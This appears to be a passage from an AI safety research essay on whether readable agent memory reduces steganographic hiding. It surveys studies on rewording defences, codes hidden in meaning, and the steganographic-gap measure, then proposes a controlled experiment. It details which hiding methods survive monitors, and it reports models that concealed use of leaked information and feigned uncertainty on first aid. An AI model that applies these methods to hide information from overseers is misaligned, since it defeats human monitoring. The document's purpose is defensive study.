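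In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested a language model as the censor. In each trial, an encoder built around a model such as GPT-4 answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weaker model to do the rewording because a stronger one might understand the code and preserve it.

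They estimated the hidden capacity of each answer, in bits, as

C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)),

where n is the length of the string and f is the share of strings that the decoder recovered perfectly. If it recovers a 30-bit string 5% of the time, the capacity is about 1.2 bits per answer. The formula counts a nearly correct string as a complete failure, so it underestimates capacity somewhat, but two other methods gave similar results.

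Some of the codes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Rewording almost always cut this to less than two bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt's headline limit is three bits per kilobyte of text, or about one bit for every 80 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Rewording lowered the quality score by 8% on open-ended questions but barely affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions.

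Roger and Greenblatt concluded that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, which seems right for a long hidden calculation. Memory is a harder case because the hidden bits accumulate. At three bits per kilobyte, a 25-kilobyte notes file could hold 75 hidden bits, and an agent needs only one to record whether Monday's refund test is a fake. Rewording therefore protects better against hiding a lot of information than against hiding a single important fact.

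They also expected rewording to fail on some kinds of text. If a model illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a weaker model rewording the text may be unable to produce another that works as well. In a program, it may be unable to determine whether swapping two steps would break something. Programming agents' notes contain many such details.

### Hidden content in the meaning

Rewording is supposed to keep the meaning, so it should also keep any message hidden in the meaning. Anderson and Petitcolas gave an example of such a message in 1998. A writer could encode it in the places a short story mentions and their order, and a censor could then remove it only by reworking the plot.

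*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tests how much this matters. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and encode the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in the summary. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In this invented data, nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the financial facts alone would give about 70% accuracy. Before another model reworded the summaries, the trained model scored 100% with each of the six codes tested.

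| What carried the code | Accuracy after mild rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Aggressive rewording disrupted the codes hidden in formatting and wording but barely affected the two hidden in meaning. It also damaged the honest content in 16% of sampled summaries. "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half". One summary changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. The researchers had taught the model these codes directly, so a code that arose on its own during training might be less robust.

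Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found much the same in chains of thought. With all four models and both sets of questions they tried, messages carried by patterns of reasoning survived standard rewording better than messages carried by particular words. When they told the rewording model which pattern to remove, exact recovery of the messages fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, to between 20% and 41%. However, a real overseer would first have to guess the pattern.

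A developer could also have a second model reword the notes during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests this for chains of thought to prevent drift. If the model starts using a private shorthand, the rewording garbles it and the model does worse, so training favours language that the other model can understand. Training might instead find a code that survives the rewording, so the *Roadmap* proposes using a very different rewording model after training, in the hope that such a code wouldn't survive both.

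### Room to hide is not a reason to hide

Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026), in *StegoMemory*, found that models instructed to hide a string in an agent's memory transmitted it exactly in 20.1% of 14,000 trials. After encoding, the largest loss occurred when the system wrote the memory. This is good evidence that readable memory can carry hidden content, but it isn't evidence of pressure to hide information, because the models were told to do so.

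The same is true of nearly all the evidence in this section. The prisoners want to escape, and the loan model learned its codes from examples. An agent that only needs to remember a file size limit has no such reason to hide it. A 25-kilobyte file holds about 4,000 words of plain English, so an agent would not need the file's 75 hidden bits for extra space. The hidden capacity matters mainly for facts that would lower the agent's reward if it wrote them openly.

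For those facts, the added-capacity view has a strong case. A code in a notes file lasts as long as the file does, and extra stored text can make hiding easier, as in the cost model. A hidden message could also reach a later session if the model's output returns as input, but memory is much more dependable.

### What an overseer can do with a file

Readable memory also helps with oversight. Developers can't search an agent's past activations, but they can keep every version of its notes file, read it whenever they have reason to, and change it before the agent sees it again.

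**Searching** the notes leaves them unchanged, so the agent loses nothing. It takes computing and staff time, and reduces the privacy of any users the notes describe. Searching for suspicious words will miss euphemisms like "Keep Monday's refund amount", but a better monitor can reread the same file a year later. Keeping an archive also makes some codes riskier to use. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that the more text a monitor collects, the better it can estimate what normal text looks like, so a writer can safely hide less in each page. But if search results affect the agent's reward, searching becomes grading, and the pressure to hide returns.

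The overseer can also give the notes to another model and check whether the agent learns more from them. In the loan experiment, this comparison exposed all six codes, including the two that rewording missed. The model that knew the code beat one that didn't by 27 to 52 points. For the capital-letter code, part of the gap arose because the comparison model struggled with an unfamiliar style. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the summaries in its own style. The overseer also has to test for the right information, since a comparison based on loan decisions wouldn't reveal a hidden password.

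Rewriting notes can lose much of the information in them, at least when the software shortens them in the process. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which Claude summarised 2,000 facts about drugs, reducing 111,000 characters to 3,000. Claude could then answer 40% of questions about them, and for the rest it replied that it didn't have the information. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that two memory systems that rewrite each session kept less of the relevant evidence as sessions got longer.

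Shortening may not be the main problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. It also cites a test on a set of programming tasks in which replacing old material with placeholders worked as well as summarising it and cost less. Errors can also build up when a model keeps rewriting what it has already rewritten. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents scored 20.8 points higher when they could add and delete entries but not edit them.

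Keeping each entry exactly as the agent wrote it improves accuracy, but it also preserves any code in the wording. Mukhopadhyay and Nair saw losses when the system wrote the memory, which suggests that ordinary memory software may already destroy some hidden messages by accident. A developer who makes the software more accurate could remove that protection without noticing.

Another kind of rewriting tries to translate a code instead of destroying it. For the coin problem, the researchers who ran the loan experiment trained a small model to reword coded reasoning so that a reader without the code could use it, while the original model still gave the same answers. This nearly closed the gap between the two readers. But the code had only four secret words, and the training needed a model that already understood them.

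A form with fixed fields limits hidden content much more tightly than rewriting does. If each entry names one of 64 tests, one of four results and one of eight next steps, it can carry at most 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 bits, hidden or not. If the software fills in the test and the result from its own logs, the agent controls only the three bits for the next step. This is like Lampson's proposal to let the customer work out the bill.

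The agent can no longer record anything the form's designer didn't expect. If it discovers that a server rejects files over 10 megabytes, the form may have no field for that. If the form is the agent's only memory, it could therefore recreate the pressure that Hoagy expected from narrow, compulsory notes. The agent might also leave the limit in a code comment, where the overseer isn't looking.

Some fields make memory more useful, though. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a fault in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on using it. The fault appeared in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

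Wiping the file after every session makes the agent nearly memoryless in Lampson's sense. It also throws away everything the agent has learned, and the agents at OpenAI showed that an agent without lasting storage may find some elsewhere. Deleting only selected entries can lose much less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which keeping every entry led to worse results than having no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while removing contradicted entries kept accuracy up. The developer should still save a copy of whatever it deletes, or it will destroy its own evidence.

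These drawbacks suggest rewording only part of the notes. Software could copy exact figures and users' constraints into fixed fields and check them against the logs, while a second model rewords everything else. The compaction test gives this approach some support, since extracting the constraints in a separate step preserved most of them. However, the agent would still decide which of its discoveries to mention, and that choice can also carry a message.

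## Which experiments would decide between the two views?

The two views predict different results if researchers train some models with a readable memory and others without one, then compare how much information each group hides. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The training would be fairly easy to set up, but researchers would need a good measure of hidden information and far more training runs than usual.

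### Measuring what a text hides

Usman Anwar, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues propose a measure in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. It compares two readers of the same text. The Receiver knows any code the text might contain, while the Sentinel is about as capable but doesn't know the code. Each answers a question with the text and without it. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between how much the text helps one and how much it helps the other:

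Δ = [U_R(Y | X, Z) − U_R(Y | X)] − [U_S(Y | X, Z) − U_S(Y | X)].

Here Z is the text, X is everything else the readers can see, Y is the correct answer, and U is the best average score that the Receiver (R) or the Sentinel (S) can achieve.

Suppose an agent at a parcel depot has to remember whether each parcel belongs on the red shelf or the blue one, and it has written a letter to customers about opening hours. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the letter, the trained agent names the right shelf 95% of the time, and a copy of the model from before training does so 59% of the time. The letter therefore raises the agent's accuracy by 45 points and the copy's by 9, a gap of 36 points. Dividing that gap by 45 gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means that the outside reader can't recover four fifths of the useful information.

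The researchers tried this on the coin problem. They trained one model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its normalised gap was 0.92 against a reader that could decode none of these words and 0.29 against one that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon". A second model used only "Sun" and "Moon", and its gap was 0.70 against a reader that could decode neither. The gaps of 0.29 and 0.70 both came from readers that could not decode two of the code words, so counting unfamiliar words would be a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

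The size of the gap depends on the choice of outside reader. If the reader is worse at the task, the gap can be positive even when nothing is hidden. The gap can also be negative, as when a small model gained more from plain reasoning than a larger one did because it had started from a lower score. The gap shrinks if the reader has longer to think, since the reader may then work out the code. Researchers should therefore fix the reader and its thinking time in advance, and check any positive result with a stronger reader.

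A text can have a gap of zero without being informative. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* (2025) gives two conditions for successful monitoring: the text must contain the information, and the monitor must be able to extract it. An empty notes file fails the first condition but still has a gap of zero. It is therefore better to report both halves of the formula as well as their difference.

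Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of test questions, some hidden message exists that none of them would reveal. A message can also depend on something missing from the test. For example, the letter might encode only whether the shelf matches the colour of a sign on the depot wall. If the sign's colour is random, even a reader that knows the code learns nothing about the shelf until it sees the sign. These problems are serious for anyone auditing a real product, but much smaller in an experiment where the researchers choose the information themselves, because they know what to ask and can show both readers everything the agent will see.

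### Two simpler tests

Researchers can also have another model reword an agent's notes and see whether the agent does worse. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tried a version of this on chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded 10,000 correct mathematics solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original solutions and another on the reworded ones. The two copies had very similar accuracy on new problems.

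Roger thought the rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any link between the text's style and the later reasoning. If so, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the observed loss, or about 7 points of accuracy, whereas reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

Anthropic later used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that either result is ambiguous. If accuracy doesn't fall, the code may have survived the rewording, or the newly trained copy may never have learned to use it. If accuracy falls, the rewording may have damaged honest content. To help account for that damage, researchers could reword notes known to be open as a control, measure the loss of accuracy, and subtract it.

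Notes are easier to test this way than reasoning in progress. Interrupting a model to reword its latest thoughts can distract it, and in one trial just asking for thoughts in labelled blocks cut accuracy by 7%. An agent already reads its notes file as input at the start of a session, so researchers can reword the file beforehand without interrupting the agent.

The other test checks for state in the KV cache by rebuilding the cache from the text alone, as Kontonis and colleagues did with MEMENTO. Researchers could train some models with kept caches and some with rebuilt ones, then test every model both ways, to avoid the mismatch between training and testing that made the MEMENTO result hard to interpret.

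Planting a fact makes the result easier to interpret. *AbridgeKV* inserted values into 93 solutions to competition problems, compressed the surrounding text into cache entries, and asked for the values after up to eight more compressions. The model recalled them in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for a model that kept its full cache. Removing the entries for the block containing the value reduced recall to zero. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the model itself could use the information.

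### A depot with five parcels

The depot can serve as the main experiment because nothing in it is dangerous. In the first session, a model learns the shelf (red or blue) and weight (heavy or light) of each of five parcels, which is ten bits of state. It then writes a letter to customers about opening hours. The software wipes the context and the cache, so only text can reach the second session. In that session, the model gets its letter back and has to give the shelf and weight of every parcel. It also writes a report on where the parcels went.

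The model earns reward for correct answers and loses some if a judge finds anything in the letter that doesn't belong in a letter about opening hours. Every version of the experiment includes the letter, because models without memory would otherwise have no channel, hidden or open. The letter also reflects real use, since Salem and colleagues point out that people often paste a model's earlier output into a new session. Ten bits should be manageable, because in tests by Schulz and colleagues, a mid-sized model learned to pass five hidden values within about a hundred training steps, and several stronger models could pass ten when given a prompt with examples.

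The versions differ in the notes file and in what the grader penalises:

| Version | Notes file | What loses reward, besides an odd letter |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | Nothing |
| Ample notes | 200 words | Nothing |
| Tight notes | Six words | Nothing |
| Charged notes | 200 words | Every word in the notes |
| Graded notes | 200 words | Notes that reveal a shelf colour |
| Ungraded notes, shared reward | 200 words | A report that mentions a shelf colour |
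| Ungraded notes, separate rewards | 200 words | The same kind of report, but the penalty affects only how the model learns to write reports |

Shelf colours represent content a developer might penalise, such as an admission of cheating. Mentions of the parcels' weights are never penalised, so they serve as a control within every run that has graded notes.

Researchers would have to measure the letter and the notes separately. Suppose a model writes everything plainly in its notes and also hides a copy in the letter. An outside reader given both texts would do as well as the trained model, so the gap between them would be zero even though the model is still hiding information in the letter. The added-capacity view predicts this behavior, so measuring the texts together would bias the experiment against that view. Because the trained model may have come to rely on its notes, the researchers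 might have to train a copy of it briefly to read letters alone.

Researchers should also check whether the model uses the hidden copy. They can swap in a letter about a different set of parcels, keep the notes the same, and see whether the answers change.

### What each view predicts

The evidence so far suggests five predictions. Each could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
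|---|---|---|
| Memory lowers hidden information when nothing is penalised | Ample notes and no memory | The letters contain as much hidden information with notes as without them, or more |
| Memory does not lower it for penalised content | Shelf colours with graded notes and with no memory | Hidden information about colours falls as far as hidden information about weights |
| Tight room or costly words bring hiding back | Tight or charged notes and ample notes | The models drop whatever doesn't fit, or write it openly and accept the charge |
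| Ungraded notes do better than graded ones only with separate rewards | Graded notes and both ungraded versions | Ungraded notes with a shared reward hide clearly less than graded notes, or separate rewards don't help |
| A hidden channel that a model has already learned persists | Models trained without memory, before and after they receive notes | Hidden information falls to the level in models that always had notes |

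The two views differ most directly on the first prediction, which must hold if the substitution view is right and fail if the added-capacity view is right. In Gao and colleagues' face editor, a permitted route for fine detail reduced the signs of hiding, which supports substitution. Roger found little hidden reasoning in a model with plenty of room, which is also encouraging, but didn't compare it with a model that had no room.

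However, giving a model room to write doesn't guarantee readable text. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning but wrote perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. The nonsensical passages may have been useless to the models, in which case they hid nothing. Measuring the gap between what the model and a reader can get from these passages would help test this.

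The more careful supporters of each view should expect the same result for penalised content. Penalties on reasoning led to concealment in OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* and to replacement wording in the experiments by Skaf and colleagues. If colours moved into the open notes despite an effective penalty, substitution would be much stronger than the current evidence suggests.

This prediction could fail merely because the grader is too simple. A model might write "tomato shelf" instead of "red shelf", which a person would understand but a simple grader would miss. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to convey loan decisions through the tone of a summary. An untrained model could read the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. In the depot, the grader should be a capable model that penalises any note from which it can infer the colour.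 A different model should measure the gap, because the trained model may learn to evade the grader in ways that don't work on other readers.

The two views also make different predictions about how the amount of room affects hiding. If substitution is right, hiding should rise as space gets tighter or as length is penalized more heavily. If memory only adds capacity, the amount of room should make little difference to the letters. There is little evidence so far. Feron's small models became more open about hints as their reasoning got shorter, which counts slightly against substitution's prediction. Roger's result makes it unlikely that mild limits on length lead to a lot of hidden reasoning, but all the reasoning in that test was produced under a fairly generous limit.

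A six-word limit may also lead a model to abbreviate instead of using steganography. It could write "RH" for red and heavy and fit all five parcels into five words. An outside reader that knows the task would probably understand this but might not understand a more arbitrary shorthand, so the experiment should measure the notes' readability separately.

Testing the prediction about ungraded notes would show whether a penalty on one text spreads to another through the reward, but it wouldn't distinguish the two views. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* suggests that it does spread. The researchers trained small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. The models earned reward for using the leak and lost some for admitting it in their reasoning or in a summary afterwards. Even when the penalty applied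 only to the summary, the admissions also disappeared from the reasoning. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a notes file.

The same study offers indirect evidence that concealment can persist when the task changes. The researchers trained models on three kinds of question, then tested them on a fourth kind and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. The models kept using the leak without admitting it. On one question about burns, a model pretended to be unsure of basic first aid and then agreed with the user about essential oils. But the published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and the effect was weaker when the leak appeared in ordinary prose. The models were also only leaving out an admission they didn't need, which is different from maintaining a code.

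Another reason to expect hiding to persist is that, once a code in the letter gives the model all the right answers, the model earns nothing more by writing the same facts in a notes file. Training would favour the switch only if hiding still had some disadvantage, such as an occasional penalty from the judge. Researchers should give the notes file to models that have already learned to hide, test them immediately, and test them again after further training. They should also train some copies further without notes, to check whether the code fades by itself. If the code survives further training with notes, adding a notes file to an existing product would achieve less than providing one from the start.

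### Why this takes so many training runs

Suppose the researchers decide in advance that a run counts as hiding if its letters have a gap of at least ten points. Without memory, 20% of runs learn to hide, and memory reduces this to 10%. The number of runs needed in each version is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, the top comes to about 1.99 and the bottom to 0.01, so each version needs about 199 runs. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

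Seven versions would take 1,393 runs, or 199 per version. A stricter threshold to allow for testing five predictions would raise this to 297 runs per version if the 5% risk is divided equally among them.

Extra test letters from the same model can't replace these runs, because they don't show what another run would do. Whether a model finds a code depends partly on luck early in training, and the result affects every later letter from that model. If the correlation between letters from the same run is ρ, m letters from one run count as only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent letters. With a thousand letters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A few hundred letters per run are still useful for measuring that run accurately.

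Published studies are much smaller than this. Roger and Greenblatt averaged one of their results over six training runs, and the study of leaked information used four. In Skaf and colleagues' coin task, the model learned to evade the monitor in one of three runs with the final settings. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1% to 91%.

A small experiment could also seem to confirm the prediction that memory makes no difference to penalised content, because it will often miss even a large difference. Showing that a 20% rate hasn't fallen by as much as ten percentage points would take about 252 runs per version, at the same 80% power. Comparing colours with weights inside the same runs should take fewer runs, since anything peculiar to a run affects both.

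### Cheaper designs

About 20 runs without memory would be a sensible first step. If no model learned to hide information in these runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, but it would be too low for the main experiment to be practical, because there would be little hiding for memory to reduce.

The researchers could then show every model a few examples of plain notes and of a code in the letter before reinforcement learning begins. Both options would be available from the start, so many more runs should use the code when there is no memory. If memory cut the share of runs that use the code from 80% to 40%, the researchers would need only 23 runs per version. The two views disagree mainly about which option reward favours, and this design tests that. It can't estimate how often a code would emerge in ordinary training.

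Measuring how much the model hides in each run, instead of sorting runs into two groups, would save more runs. About 17 runs per version are enough if memory lowers the average amount hidden by one standard deviation (the typical spread between runs). The saving may be smaller if the model hides nothing in most runs and a lot in a few, because the average then depends on those few.

The persistence prediction takes the least compute to test. Researchers can take a model that has learned to hide information, make two copies, and continue training one with notes and one without. The copies share the compute-intensive early training, and comparing them removes much of the variation between runs. Researchers need several such models from separate runs, though, because each model provides only one comparison.

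An AI company could also start by testing the models it already has. OpenAI has a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments that measures how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. Running the suite on the same agent with and without a notes tool would cost far less than training. The comparison would show whether the tool makes the agent easier to monitor, but not how much state the agent hides or what it would learn from training with the tool.

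To keep the price of hundreds of training runs reasonable, researchers would probably have to use small models for all but a handful of them.

### Would results from small models transfer?

If small models failed to hide information, that would be weak evidence that large ones would fail too. In the knapsack runs where Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, a hundred failures with the smaller model would have produced a precise but misleading estimate for the larger one.

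But bigger models don't always learn hidden reasoning sooner. Of the six models that Schulz and colleagues trained on worked examples, the largest, Inkling, hadn't learned to reason inside innocent-looking text after twice as much training as it needed to learn to pass messages. Several smaller models did learn to reason this way, though they had more training relative to what they needed for messages. The researchers found no stable pattern across models and tasks.

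Larger models may also be better at using open notes. In experiments by Kontonis and colleagues, learning to work from summaries lowered the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 6.3 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter one by 3.5 points. In the cost model, both plain writing and hiding could therefore get easier as models grow, and the balance could shift toward either one.

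Results about the cache seem more likely to transfer across model sizes. The planted passcode leaked to a similar degree in both Qwen models, and a trace survived for up to seven further summaries in a tiny four-layer transformer. But how much a model learns to rely on the leak could well change with size.

A good compromise would be to run the full experiment on small models, then repeat the comparison between ample notes and no memory at two or three larger sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. The larger models should also get the examples of both options first. Otherwise, a difference between sizes might arise only because one model happened to discover the code and another didn't.

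The depot experiment could show whether ordinary training pressure moves information between open notes and hidden channels. But even a large model trained in the depot would be responding to rewards for naming shelves, and would have no reason of its own to keep a colour secret. A model that wanted to deceive its developer might keep using a hidden channel in conditions where the depot models stopped.
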